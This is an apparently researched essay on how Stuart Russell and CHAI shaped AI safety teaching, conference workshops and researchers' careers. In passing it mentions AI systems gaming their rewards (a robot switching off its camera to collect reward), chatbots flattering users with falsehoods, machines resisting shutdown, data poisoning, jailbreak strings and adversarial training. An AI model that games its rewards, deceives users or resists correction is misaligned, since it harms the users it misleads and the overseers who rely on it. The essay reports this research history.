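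The changes he listed for a fifth edition were mostly about language models. He would first explain that the models have grown and now learn from much more data. He would also cover reasoning, in which a model works on a problem before answering, and post-training, the further training that makes a model helpful and polite and teaches it to refuse some requests. He didn't expect a large revision, because researchers understand these methods in outline but lack a detailed theory of them.

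Post-training is the part of current practice closest to the aim of Russell's agenda, because companies use it to try to make their systems act in people's interests. Yet he expects it to need little space in the textbook, because a textbook needs settled principles and this subject has few. Chatbots also give him a new example of a badly chosen objective. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported his view that companies train chatbots to please their users, so the chatbots may tell people what they want to hear even when it is false. He proposed that a system that lacks information should put humanity's interests before an individual user's.

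Russell defended keeping the older chapters. He argued that expert systems were in fashion in the 1980s, and if researchers had abandoned neural networks then, there would be no language models now. He also argued that a neural network resembles an electrical circuit more than a program, and that engineers stopped wiring circuits together for each calculation once they had general-purpose computers. Researchers train circuits rather than programs because even a small change usually breaks a program, which makes it hard to improve one gradually. He wondered whether someone could design a programming language without that weakness. If he writes a fifth edition along these lines, students will still spend most of their time on methods that assume a known objective, partly for reasons unrelated to safety.

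### What the adoption figures can't show

Most claims about the textbook's influence rest on the number of universities that use it. In the preface to the third edition, Russell and Norvig mentioned a list on their own website of more than 1,000 schools that "have used" the book. MIRI and the 2011 forum post both gave 1,200. The author's note in a British edition of Russell's *Human Compatible* gives more than 1,300, and the Royal Society gives more than 1,500. The press repeats the 1,500 figure without a source, as in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* (2026).

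Nobody seriously disputes that this is the leading AI textbook. AI4K12's *Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a list of school teaching resources, calls the third edition the standard textbook for undergraduate AI courses. But the adoption figures seem to come largely from the book's authors, and a list of schools that "have used" it would still include a department that taught from the first edition in 1997 and then switched to another book.

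Even an accurate, current count of schools using the textbook would show little about whether students are taught safety. It would leave out how many students take the course, which edition they own, and whether the lecturer requires the book or only recommends it. More than 1,000 schools had used it by 2009, so its popularity can't be a result of the agenda. A department might have bought the fourth edition for its chapters on deep learning. At most, the figures show that Russell had an audience that no other advocate of AI safety could match.

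The chapters that lecturers assign matter more. In the third edition's preface, Russell and Norvig estimated that each chapter needs about a week of lectures and the whole book two semesters, and suggested that a one-semester course choose chapters to suit the class. The same estimate applies to the fourth edition. A lecturer with one semester will probably begin with Chapter 1, which gives many students a good chance of reading its criticism of the standard model. Chapter 27 is among the easiest to cut, and section 16.7 comes at the end of its chapter.

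### Lectures, exercises and separate courses

The slides and course outlines that lecturers put online show some of how they use the new material. Braun's Lübeck course on automated planning and acting is the clearest case of influence. She taught it in the summer of 2020, within months of the fourth edition's release. Her slides contrast the first three editions, in which people give the machine its objective, with the fourth, in which the machine has to infer a hidden objective. The last of the course's eight topics had two parts. One covered provably beneficial AI. The other, which took up many more slides, covered robots that take account of what people expect of them and drew on the work of Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues.

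An online course outline that follows the US edition gives one hour, *Lecture 27*, to the chapter on philosophy, ethics and safety. That hour is supposed to cover the limits of AI, bias, privacy, weapons, fairness, transparency, and safety and alignment. Students might learn that alignment is a recognised subject, but they could hardly learn to solve an assistance game.

These are only two courses, and lecturers who publish their notes may be unusually interested in new material. A proper test would compare syllabuses from before and after 2020 at universities that use the book, and check what students had to do for marks. Exercises would be especially useful evidence, because students spend most effort on what they have to solve. A lecturer who sets an exercise on unknown preferences has given the subject more weight than one who assigns the whole book but examines students only on search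 and probability. The third edition printed its exercises at the end of each chapter. For the fourth, Pearson's page for the Global Edition of *Artificial Intelligence* advertises a website that contains them all.

Universities can also teach safety in separate courses. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has written a textbook for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates studying AI safety and alignment, ethics or policy. It draws on safety engineering and economics as well as machine learning, and its description presents safety as a problem for society and not only for machine-learning researchers. The book came from the safety community outside academic computer science, so a course built on it owes more to that community than to Russell, even if students also read his work.

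The two approaches rest on different ideas of what the subject is. Braun's slides on provably beneficial AI end with the claim that it "isn't 'AI safety' or 'AI Ethics,' it's AI". If that is right, a separate course is not enough, because everyone else goes on learning the standard model. But a separate course can spend a semester on material that an introductory lecturer covers in an hour, and it can include current language models. Because it is optional, though, it mostly reaches students who were already interested.

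The third edition of a competing introductory textbook has a new chapter on the social impact of AI and a section on the subject for each of the other chapters, which spreads the material more evenly than Russell and Norvig did. Social impact is closer to AI ethics than to losing control of machines, so the comparison suggests that ethics would have entered introductory courses even without Russell. It doesn't suggest that beginners would have read, in the first five pages of their textbook, that the usual way of designing AI is probably wrong.

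## Who brought safety into the major conferences?

Russell could rewrite the opening of his own textbook, but no one person decides what a large conference publishes. Each year, new committees run NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI, IJCAI and ICLR (another big machine-learning conference), and thousands of reviewers judge the papers. People who wanted safety on the programme could organise workshops, get papers past reviewers with no interest in the subject, or persuade a conference to name safety in its call for papers, the notice that tells researchers what to submit. Researchers did all three, and the programmes show where Russell or CHAI was involved.

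### The AAAI workshops of 2015 and 2016

AAAI held a workshop on AI and ethics at its conference in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015. The Future of Life Institute had announced its open letter only two weeks earlier, so the speakers must have written their papers before anyone could sign it. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales edited the papers, and dblp lists none by Russell. Several came from the outside community, including the paper on the shutdown problem by Soares, Yudkowsky and their co-authors, and one by Tegmark on "friendly" AI. AAAI treated the workshop as a matter of social responsibility, and its conference report in *AI Magazine* grouped it with an open house for the public and a tutorial on technological unemployment.

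*1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (University of Liverpool, 2015) is an account by one of the speakers, whose group verifies robots. The group had built a filter that screens the options a robot is considering. If a person is about to fall into a hole, the filter removes every option that ends with the person in the hole, so the robot may choose to bump into them. The group then used model checking, which systematically searches the states a system can reach, to prove that the filter worked as intended.

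Many people at the workshop preferred to give a machine a single utility function. The Liverpool speaker saw the same difficulty with this that the shutdown paper addressed. During training, a machine might learn to avoid situations in which a human trainer would force it to make lower-scoring choices. A robot engineer could therefore see why Yudkowsky's problem mattered without Russell there to explain it.

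Russell was much more involved the next year. RankDBLP lists him as one of seven editors of the papers from the follow-up workshop, which met in Phoenix on 13 February 2016. According to the programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016), he also spoke on value alignment and sat on the closing panel. Tegmark and his colleague Richard Mallah opened the three afternoon sessions on safety by describing the grants Musk had funded and how the projects fitted together. Manuela Veloso, who had won one of the grants, also spoke, so Musk's money probably did as much as Russell to fill the afternoon programme. The workshop also included a sceptical talk by Walsh on why the singularity may never happen.

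Russell also argued for "a fundamental reorientation of the field" that year in the opening keynote of a series of talks and workshops outside the conferences. According to FHI, more than 50 people from 25 institutions attended, but average daily attendance was 15. These were small, sympathetic audiences, so someone had to bring the subject to the major conferences to reach researchers who hadn't thought about it.

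### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford, organised more of the early machine-learning workshops than Russell did. In *CfP*, a call for papers dated 5 April, Steinhardt (2016) invited submissions to Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, a workshop at ICML. He asked how anyone can be confident that a system will keep performing well when its inputs are new or hostile. His examples were self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants.

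Steinhardt's co-organisers were Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State, Percy Liang of Stanford, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI. The call doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, although MIRI was the institute best known for its concern about them. It does contain a faint trace of Russell in Steinhardt's hope of keeping AI systems "robust and beneficial in the long run". The phrase echoes the title of the research priorities that Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had published the year before. Dietterich had co-written the letter that accompanied them.

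Steinhardt also co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which appeared online in June 2016, two days before the workshop met. His co-authors Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. John Schulman worked at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano was a doctoral student at Berkeley, though not in Russell's group. The paper therefore came mostly from people who trained neural networks at companies.

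They illustrated their five problems with an office cleaning robot:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Loopholes in the reward.** The robot earns its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Costly supervision.** The robot should throw away rubbish and keep lost property, but it can't ask its owner about every object.
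- **Exploration.** The robot tries new ways to mop, and one of them is to put the wet mop in an electrical socket.
- **Changed conditions.** The robot learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous on a factory floor.

The first two problems arise because the designer's objective is wrong, which is Russell's complaint about the standard model. The vacuum cleaner in his textbook, which dumps its dirt so it can clean it up again, would fit the second problem. In the third, the objective is right but impractical to check often. In the last two, the objective may be good, and the harm comes from how the machine learns.

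A conference organiser could adopt the list in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" without accepting Russell's framework, because none of the problems requires a machine that is uncertain about its objective. A programmer can penalise a robot for disturbing the room, or train it in more kinds of building, while staying within the standard model. The paper mentions the assistance game only as one of several ideas for limiting side effects. It also says that extreme scenarios aren't needed to discuss accidents productively. Statisticians had studied the effects of changed conditions for years under other names, so some researchers could work on "safety" without changing their subject.

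The drawback, from Russell's point of view, was that researchers could treat safety as a list of faults to fix one at a time without changing the foundation he thought was wrong. He and his staff answered in the *CHAI 2020 Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) that they had formally shown that many problems studied by other safety groups fit inside the assistance-game framework. But the framework could describe those problems without helping the people working on them, who did not need to learn it first.

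### From reliability to alignment

The reliability workshop moved to NeurIPS that December, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the Berkeley student who had led the work on assistance games, joined the organisers. Steinhardt's *CfP* (2016), the September call, added "value learning", a topic missing from the April call. It covered how a system should act when it is uncertain about its value function, and whether the system reflects the values of its users. Anca Dragan gave an invited talk, *Learning Reliable Objectives* (Dragan, 2016). This is as close as the workshops come to a visible effect of Russell's agenda, though the topic might have appeared anyway, since people in the outside community were already writing about value learning.

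Outside organisations also sponsored the NeurIPS workshop, including Open Philanthropy and two institutes in the Cambridge risk community, one of them CSER. CSER wrote in *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* that it supported such workshops because they "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue."

In December 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Steinhardt organised another NeurIPS workshop with David Duvenaud of Toronto and David Krueger of Montreal. They called it *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* (NeurIPS), using Russell's vocabulary where organisers a year earlier had preferred the word "reliable". They defined the problem in terms of incentives, expecting machines with misaligned incentives to cause trouble as such people do in any organisation. The speakers included Satinder Singh of CHAI, Christiano and the deep-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow.

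After 2017 the agenda became one of several strands of safety research. According to the Future of Life Institute's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019), the organisers of the workshop, held at ICLR in May 2019, wanted to bring together people who studied near-term and long-term safety. They divided the subject into specification (defining what the system is for), robustness, and assurance (monitoring and controlling the system). Hadfield-Menell spoke on value alignment under specification, which also included fairness. Assurance included privacy and interruptibility, the subject of the off-switch game.

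Steinhardt's line of work continued separately. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), by Hendrycks, Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, offered a new list of problems for the age of large models. Schulman and Steinhardt had also co-written *Concrete Problems*. The new paper grouped its problems under robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which covers wider hazards such as cyberattacks. A NeurIPS workshop on 9 December 2022 used the same four headings.

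NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* described alignment as "building models that represent and safely optimize difficult-to-specify human values." This takes from Russell the idea that values are hard to write down, but leaves out his remedy, which is to make the model uncertain about them. A model could fit the workshop's description by optimising its best guess about human values without any uncertainty. The workshop listed no founding member of CHAI as an organiser or invited speaker. However, one poster, by Alex Turner and two colleagues, built on the agenda's mathematics by using an assistance game to analyse side effects.

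*NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) described the event as the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference, as far as its organisers knew, to discuss existential risk explicitly. If they were right, six years of earlier workshops had brought safety into these conferences largely by not mentioning the fear that motivated many of the people who ran them. The 2022 organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for researchers who explained well how their work related to existential risk. The workshop met days after ChatGPT's release, which came too late to influence its themes or most of its papers.

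### Engineers who already worked on safety

Some of the people who ran safety workshops came from safety engineering, a much older field than AI safety. Engineers who build aircraft, railways, medical devices and nuclear plants have long had to show that a failure is unlikely to kill anyone. They list the ways a system could cause harm, estimate how likely each is, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. They often give regulators a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use.

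An engineer can trace a line of ordinary code back to the requirement it satisfies, but can't do that with one of the millions of weights in a neural network that recognises pedestrians. Once carmakers put such networks into vehicles, safety engineers needed help from AI researchers, whatever either group thought about superintelligence.

AAAI hosted SafeAI, a workshop on AI safety, in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, and IJCAI hosted a sister workshop, AISafety, in Macao that August. CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) lists among its editors Huáscar Espinoza of CEA LIST, a French public research institute with a background in industrial systems, and Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace company Lockheed Martin. CEUR-WS's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (2019) also lists Freddy Lecue of Thales, which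 makes defence and transport equipment. Gleirscher, who was visiting a group at York that works on high-integrity systems, forwarded the SafeAI call to a mailing list for system-safety engineers (*CfP*, 2018). York's John McDermid joined the organisers for 2020.

The topics in EasyChair's *SafeAI 2019* include standards, certification, experience with AI in factories, hospitals and cars, and "scalable oversight", the name used in *Concrete Problems* for the problem of costly supervision. A team from IBM won the best-paper award, according to CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019), for a way to detect training data that an attacker has tampered with. Their method groups the examples by how they activate the network and looks for a group that stands apart. This is computer security research, and it would also have suited a workshop with no connection to Russell's agenda.

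The engineers had help from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, whose centre, CSER, helped to organise SafeAI. He was an editor both times, and Mallah of the Future of Life Institute joined for Macao. dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* lists an invited talk by Peter Eckersley that would be unusual at a conventional safety engineering conference. It was on impossibility theorems in value alignment, and its subtitle was "why your AGI should not have a utility function". AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

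Safety engineers and Russell disagree less than their vocabularies suggest. Engineers assume that someone can say in advance what counts as harm, which is usually true for a braking system, and Russell also accepts fixed objectives for narrow tasks. Safety engineering therefore gives researchers a good reason to study AI in cars and clinics even without his agenda, but much less reason to study machines that resist correction.

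### Counting the organisers

The table covers the meetings described above and CHAI's own annual workshop. Its last column shows what roles Russell, CHAI's founding faculty and their students played.

| Date | Meeting | Organisers or editors | Russell and CHAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2015 | AI and Ethics, AAAI | Walsh (New South Wales) | No paper by Russell |
| 13 February 2016 | AI, Ethics and Society, AAAI | Bonet (Simón Bolívar), Koenig (Southern California), Kuipers (Michigan), Nourbakhsh (Carnegie Mellon), Russell (Berkeley), Vardi (Rice), Walsh (New South Wales) | Russell edited and spoke |
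| 23 June 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, ICML | Steinhardt, Liang (Stanford), Dietterich (Oregon State), Critch, Taylor (MIRI), Weller (Cambridge) | None organised |
| 9 December 2016 | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, NeurIPS | Steinhardt, Liang (Stanford), Hadfield-Menell (Berkeley), Weller (Cambridge), Duvenaud (Toronto) | Hadfield-Menell organised, Dragan spoke |
| May 2017, then yearly | CHAI annual workshop | CHAI (Berkeley) | CHAI's own meeting |
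| December 2017 | Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NeurIPS | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan (Berkeley), Steinhardt (Stanford), Duvenaud (Toronto), Krueger (Montreal) | Hadfield-Menell and Dragan organised, Singh spoke |
| 27 January 2019 | SafeAI, AAAI | Espinoza (CEA LIST), Ó hÉigeartaigh (Cambridge), Huang (Liverpool), Hernández-Orallo (Valencia), Castillo-Effen (Lockheed Martin) | None organised |
| 6 May 2019 | Safe Machine Learning, ICLR | Chiappa, Krakovna (DeepMind) and others | Hadfield-Menell spoke |
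| 11–12 August 2019 | AISafety, IJCAI | Espinoza (CEA), Yu (Nanyang), Huang (Liverpool), Lecue (Thales), Chen (Hong Kong), Hernández-Orallo (Valencia), Ó hÉigeartaigh (Cambridge), Mallah (Future of Life Institute) | None organised |
| 9 December 2022 | Machine Learning Safety, NeurIPS | Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Krakovna (DeepMind), Song, Steinhardt (Berkeley), Carlini (Google) | None organised or gave an invited talk |

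Russell's group helped to organise three of the nine conference workshops, and Hadfield-Menell spoke at a fourth. Excluding ICLR, for which the table names only some of the organisers, the conference workshops had 42 organiser and editor positions. Russell held one of them, Dragan one and Hadfield-Menell two, while Steinhardt held four, as many as the other three combined.

A different selection of meetings would change these numbers a little. For example, the table omits the reliability workshop's return to ICML in 2017 and IJCAI's 2016 ethics workshop. Michael Wellman, who would soon join CHAI, spoke at the IJCAI workshop about trading programs, according to the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence*. The count also excludes CHAI's looser affiliates, who numbered 18 by 2020. It can mislead about Berkeley too, because four of the five organisers in 2022 had studied or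 taught there, but Hendrycks, in *ML Safety*, names Dawn Song and Steinhardt as his doctoral advisers, not Russell.

Russell's role looks larger when judged by dates than by totals. All three workshops that his group helped to organise took place in 2016 and 2017, when association with safety was most likely to hurt a young researcher, so an established professor's support mattered more than it did in 2022. But the ICML workshop took place in the same period without him, with Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, as its senior figure. If computer scientists needed an eminent insider to vouch for safety research, Russell wasn't the only one available.

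### Papers that reviewers didn't have to call safety

CHAI focused on the main tracks of the major conferences. In the 2020 progress report, Russell and his staff explained that they sent most of their papers to the most selective conferences because they didn't want their ideas confined to a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". They believed that these papers had "helped to establish AI safety as a respectable field within mainstream AI." CHAI was funded mainly by donations, which gave it a strong incentive to believe this, but its publication list does include papers at NeurIPS, ICML, IJCAI and the main conference on human-robot interaction.

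CHAI published "Inverse Reward Design" at NeurIPS in 2017. In the paper, the robot treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wants, and this evidence is reliable only in the situations the designer had in mind. Suppose the designer thought only about grass and dirt, and the robot comes to a pool of lava. An ordinary robot would cross because the reward includes no penalty for lava. CHAI's robot allows for the possibility that the designer never thought about lava, and goes round it.

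Reviewers could like this paper for making robots more cautious in unfamiliar places without believing that machines might escape human control. In 2020 a CHAI paper on modelling human decisions won the best technical paper award at the human-robot interaction conference, where people had studied such models for years. These papers show that outsiders respected CHAI's work, but they are weaker evidence that outsiders accepted safety as a subject, because many of them could have passed as work on inverse reinforcement learning or robotics.

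### Tracks, categories and new conferences

AAAI took the clearest formal step when its *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* invited papers for the 2025 conference. The only other special track that year was on AI for social impact. AAAI published the alignment papers in a separate issue of the proceedings and repeated the track for 2026.

The call for 2026, which a linguist reprinted in Language Log's *Alignment*, lists "value alignment and reward modeling" as its first topic, meaning how to model the preferences of many different people accurately and match AI systems to them. This closely resembles Russell's programme, but reward modelling is also a standard way to train chatbots. A company trains one model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the chatbot to give answers that the first model scores highly. The chatbot pursues a learned objective as if it were the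 right one, which Russell would call another case of the standard model. The track's name also includes "alignment", a word he regrets having used.

AAAI took this step nine years after its ethics workshop in Austin and less than two years after ChatGPT, which suggests that language models prompted it. Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, one of the conference's two programme chairs, had co-written the 2023 paper on strings of characters that make chatbots answer forbidden requests. Russell also had allies in AAAI's leadership. Bart Selman of CHAI was its president from 2020 to 2022, and his successor, Francesca Rossi of IBM, had spoken in the safety sessions at Phoenix in 2016. Selman and Rossi may have made the track easier to approve, though it's unclear whether either proposed it.

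The machine-learning conferences placed safety inside broader categories. The NeurIPS 2022 call for papers, published months before ChatGPT, listed AI safety as an example of the social aspects of machine learning, alongside fairness and privacy. By 2025 ICML had put safety under trustworthy machine learning. ICLR's 2024 list had a category for "societal considerations" that included safety as an example, and in the 2025 list the same category began with alignment. Researchers choose a category when they submit a paper, and the organisers use it to find suitable reviewers. This makes a safety paper more likely to reach someone who knows the earlier work, but the paper still competes with all the other submissions.

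New conferences gave safety research more outlets. In 2018 the AAAI workshop on AI, ethics and society became a conference, AIES, sponsored jointly by AAAI and ACM. Sven Koenig, Walsh and Russell, three editors of the 2016 workshop, helped to run it, and the programme committee in AIES (2018) also includes Selman. Russell appears again in AIES (2019). AIES is mainly about AI ethics, but Russell's own association, IASEAI, later started conferences that put safety first.

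CHAI's workshop has remained invitation-only. Timelines dates the first to 5 and 6 May 2017, and by the tenth, in June 2026, the centre was inviting about 250 people to Asilomar, where AAAI's sceptical panel had met in 2009. CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026) lists 15 suggested poster topics, only two of which name provably beneficial AI or assistance games. Another is "structured safety cases", an idea CHAI has taken from engineering. At the 2025 workshop, according to CHAI, a talk on solving larger assistance games came the day before a session on "model organisms", language models in which researchers deliberately create a fault to study.

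A newer series tries to draw in machine-learning researchers who wouldn't normally attend such a meeting. Adam Gleave's non-profit, FAR.AI, held its latest Alignment Workshop in Seoul on 6 July 2026, after earlier ones in six other cities. The programme committee listed in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) includes professors from KAIST in South Korea and Fudan University in China. CHAI doesn't run the series, but Gleave worked on reward design there as a student, and counting CHAI's names on conference programmes leaves out what its former students did later.

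## Where the students went, and how other professors came to safety

Adam Gleave is one of about twenty people who took a doctorate or a postdoctoral post in CHAI's circle and have since moved on. Their later careers are a better measure of Russell's influence than a conference programme, because a professor who trained at Berkeley may supervise students for thirty years, and had to persuade a department whose members mostly work on other subjects to hire them.

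### Twenty careers

CHAI's *Our People* lists 18 former doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The table adds Scott Emmons, who did his doctorate with Russell and whom the centre lists as an affiliate, and Andrea Bajcsy, whom Russell (2023) named in *Progress Report* as one of four students who finished in the year to April 2023.

| Destination | Person | Role at Berkeley | Latest post |
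|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty post | Dorsa Sadigh | Doctorate, 2012–2017 | Stanford |
| | Jaime Fisac | Doctorate, 2013–2018 | Princeton |
| | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Doctorate, 2013–2020 | MIT |
| | Andrea Bajcsy | Doctorate, finished 2022–23 | Carnegie Mellon |
| | Karthika Mohan | Postdoc, 2017–2021 | Oregon State |
| | Erdem Biyik | Postdoc, 2022–2023 | Southern California |
| Company laboratory | Rohin Shah | Doctorate, 2014–2020 | Google DeepMind |
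| | Michael Dennis | Doctorate, 2016–2023 | Google DeepMind |
| | Scott Emmons | Doctorate | Google DeepMind |
| | Alex Turner | Research fellow, 2022–2023 | Google DeepMind |
| | Sam Toyer | Doctorate, 2018–2024 | OpenAI |
| | Olivia Watkins | Doctorate, 2019–2024 | OpenAI |
| | Smitha Milli | Doctorate, 2017–2022 | Meta |
| Non-profit | Adam Gleave | Doctorate, 2017–2023 | FAR.AI |
| | Vael Gates | Doctorate, 2016–2021 | FAR.AI |
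| | Dan Hendrycks | Doctorate, 2018–2022 | Center for AI Safety |
| | Daniel Filan | Doctoral student | MATS |
| | Lawrence Chan | Doctoral student until 2023 | METR |
| Other | Thanard Kurutach | Doctorate, 2016–2020 | Cruise (self-driving cars) |
| | Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Doctorate, 2015–2021 | Hortus AI (chief executive) |

CHAI is slow to update its list, which still gives Hadfield-Menell's old rank and shows Micah Carroll and Cassidy Laidlaw, who both began in 2020, as current students. Paria Rashidinejad, who also finished in 2022–23, isn't in the table because she stayed at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher with Russell.

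CHAI also counts people generously. Hendrycks studied with Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt, who are only affiliates of the centre. Fisac worked with Shankar Sastry, Claire Tomlin and Anca Dragan, according to *Safe Robot Learning on Hardware with Jaime Fernández Fisac* (Nash, 2019). Sadigh started her doctorate four years before the centre opened. CHAI lists Russell as an adviser to seven of the 17 doctoral students in the table, only one of whom, Hadfield-Menell, became a professor. Mohan and Biyik worked with Russell after earning their doctorates elsewhere.

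Later students seem to have been less likely to become professors. Of the 17 doctoral students, five had left by 2020, and three of those became professors. Of the twelve who left later, only Bajcsy has become one. Some of the others may still return to a university, as Fisac did after working at Waymo, another self-driving car company. But most of them finished when AI companies were competing for people who understood safety, which few companies did in 2017.

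### What the new professors study

Hadfield-Menell's appointment at MIT is the clearest case of Russell's agenda winning a place in another department. He had led the work on assistance games, and his thesis treated alignment as a principal-agent problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone you hire to act in your interest. CHAI (2020) announced in July that he had accepted the post. He was due to start in July 2021, 16 months before ChatGPT's release. His thesis had "alignment" in its title, so MIT knew his focus when it hired him. It has since promoted him to associate professor.

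Most of his group's current work, though, has little to do with assistance games. The website of his Algorithmic Alignment Group lists 31 papers from 2022 to 2025. One has "assistance games" in its title, and another by the same four people is about inferring a person's goals from conversation. Four more deal with human preferences, including a critique of training chatbots on people's ratings and a study of users who change their behaviour to steer a recommender system. Even if all six count as descending from Russell's question of how a machine can learn what people want, they make up only about a fifth of the list. Most of the rest are about attacking, inspecting and auditing neural networks, or about law and policy, and a few are about game theory.

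Hadfield-Menell similarly says on his home page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, that the group interprets and evaluates the internals of AI systems, studies how to learn robustly from human feedback, and designs social structures to oversee the systems. Learning from feedback is the closest of these to his doctoral work.

The 2025 paper on assistance games takes on a problem that Russell had left open. Hadfield-Menell wrote it with three colleagues, including Andreea Bobu, another MIT professor, who took her doctorate with Dragan but doesn't appear in CHAI's list. In the original game, the machine starts with a fixed set of goals that the person might have. In the "open-universe" version, the set has no limit, because people can want things that no programmer thought of, a difficulty Russell's paperclip example had illustrated. The machine has to draw possible goals from what the person says, and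 a language model helps by turning a conversation into a list of plausible goals. Language models had seemed to overtake Russell's agenda, but they also offer a way to make this part of it practical.

Fisac, who according to the Safe Robotics Lab joined Princeton in August 2020, had also worked on assistance games as a student. Earlier solutions assumed that the person and the robot were perfectly rational and could agree on a strategy in advance. With Dragan, Tom Griffiths, Hadfield-Menell and Gates, Fisac assumed instead that the person tries to teach the robot, though imperfectly, and that the robot knows this.

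Suppose a robot thinks a cook is equally likely to be making a soup, which needs only tomatoes, or a salad, which needs tomatoes and lettuce. The cook picks up a tomato.

- A robot that expects her to take any needed ingredient at random thinks she would pick the tomato half the time for a salad and always for a soup. It gives the soup a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 67%.
- A robot that expects her to teach thinks that for a salad she would have reached for the lettuce, say, nine times out of ten. It gives the soup 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or about 91%.

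Both robots saw her pick up the same tomato, but the second learned more from it. CHAI reports that robots built on this assumption were more competent collaborators.

At Princeton, Fisac works mainly on guarantees. His Safe Robotics Lab holds that safety "means more than a low probability of failure". Engineers who want such a guarantee typically work out the situations from which a machine can still avoid an accident, whatever other people do, and override its learned behaviour whenever it is about to leave those situations. The method comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems. Unlike an assistance game, which treats the person as a partner, it treats other people as a hazard the robot has to withstand.

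Fisac still holds part of the cooperative view. According to CHAI's profile of him, he believes safer robots will be those that win people's cooperation instead of guarding against their indifference. He also lists human–AI safety among his subjects, which includes preventing harm in conversations with a chatbot. In *Jaime Fernandez Fisac*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, he called the threshold of superintelligent or human-level AI "over-debated", so his emphasis differs noticeably from Russell's.

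The other professors work even further from AI safety. Sadigh designs algorithms for safe interaction between people and robots, and Biyik wants robots to learn from many kinds of human feedback. Mohan, who studied at UCLA with Judea Pearl, works on causal inference (working out what causes what from data) and lists AI safety among several interests. Stanford, Southern California and Oregon State could have hired them for their robotics or statistics without having any view of AI safety.

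Assistance games are a minority interest at CHAI too. Three of the 20 doctoral students the centre lists as current mention them in their profiles. Laidlaw works on methods for solving larger games, Arnaud Fickinger wants to extend assistance games with social choice theory (the study of how to combine many people's preferences), and Mark Bedaywi names them among his interests. Others study the inner workings of neural networks or the theory of reinforcement learning. The profiles are short and some are old, so a few more students may use the idea.

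Carroll's research concerns a gap in the agenda, which is that a machine that serves human preferences could also change them. A recommender system that tries to maximise clicks over several months, for example, might do it by giving people tastes that are easier to satisfy. The original assistance game can't represent this problem because it keeps the person's preferences fixed. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and Dragan published a paper at ICML in 2022 on estimating such shifts in advance and penalising a system for causing them.

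### A second generation

Stephen Casper, who did his doctorate under Russell's former student Hadfield-Menell, is already a professor himself. He had worked with CHAI before joining Hadfield-Menell's group, according to SCAI's *Stephen Casper* (2025), a profile for a conference in Singapore. He co-wrote 20 of the group's 31 papers, so he is largely responsible for its move from human preferences towards the security of language models.

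Casper works on latent adversarial training. Developers usually harden a chatbot by searching for prompts that make it misbehave and training it to refuse them, which protects it only against the kinds of attack someone has thought to try. In latent adversarial training, researchers instead disturb the numbers inside the network and train it to behave well anyway. They hope it will then resist unforeseen attacks, because many different prompts would have to work through similar changes inside the model. Casper also argued, with Hadfield-Menell and a large group of colleagues, that auditors can't examine a model rigorously if they can only send it questions and read the answers.

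None of this requires a machine that is uncertain about its objective. Casper seems to have taken the subject of alignment and a place to study it from Hadfield-Menell, but he developed his own methods.

Stephen Casper is an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School, with an affiliation at Harvard's engineering school, according to the Kennedy School's page on him. The Kennedy School trains civil servants and politicians. His appointment is good evidence that people who study government want a computer scientist who understands AI safety, but weaker evidence about whether a computer science department would have hired him.

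Andreas Haupt stayed closer to Russell's question. He named Hadfield-Menell as one of his four supervisors at MIT in *Andreas Alexander Haupt*, along with the economist Eric Maskin, who shared a Nobel prize for work on designing institutions that get people to reveal what they want. Haupt is now a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford and, according to Stanford Data Science's *Andreas Haupt*, draws on economics to study human preferences in machine learning. Maskin's influence would explain that choice of subject at least as well as Russell's would.

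Haimin Hu, who did his doctorate with Fisac at Princeton, also went on to a faculty post, at Johns Hopkins. In AIhub's *Interview with Haimin Hu* (2025), he described designing robots and cars that work with people by "rapidly aligning with human intent", which the machines infer from speech, gestures and physical contact. Some of this work was with Toyota's research institute. Roboticists can now use "aligning" this way without referring to superintelligence.

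Students also move in the other direction, to Berkeley. Biyik studied with Sadigh at Stanford before his postdoctoral year with Russell and Dragan. Julian Yocum, whom Hadfield-Menell advised at MIT, began a doctorate at CHAI in 2024. Such exchanges are normal in an established field, but they make it harder to tell who influenced whom.

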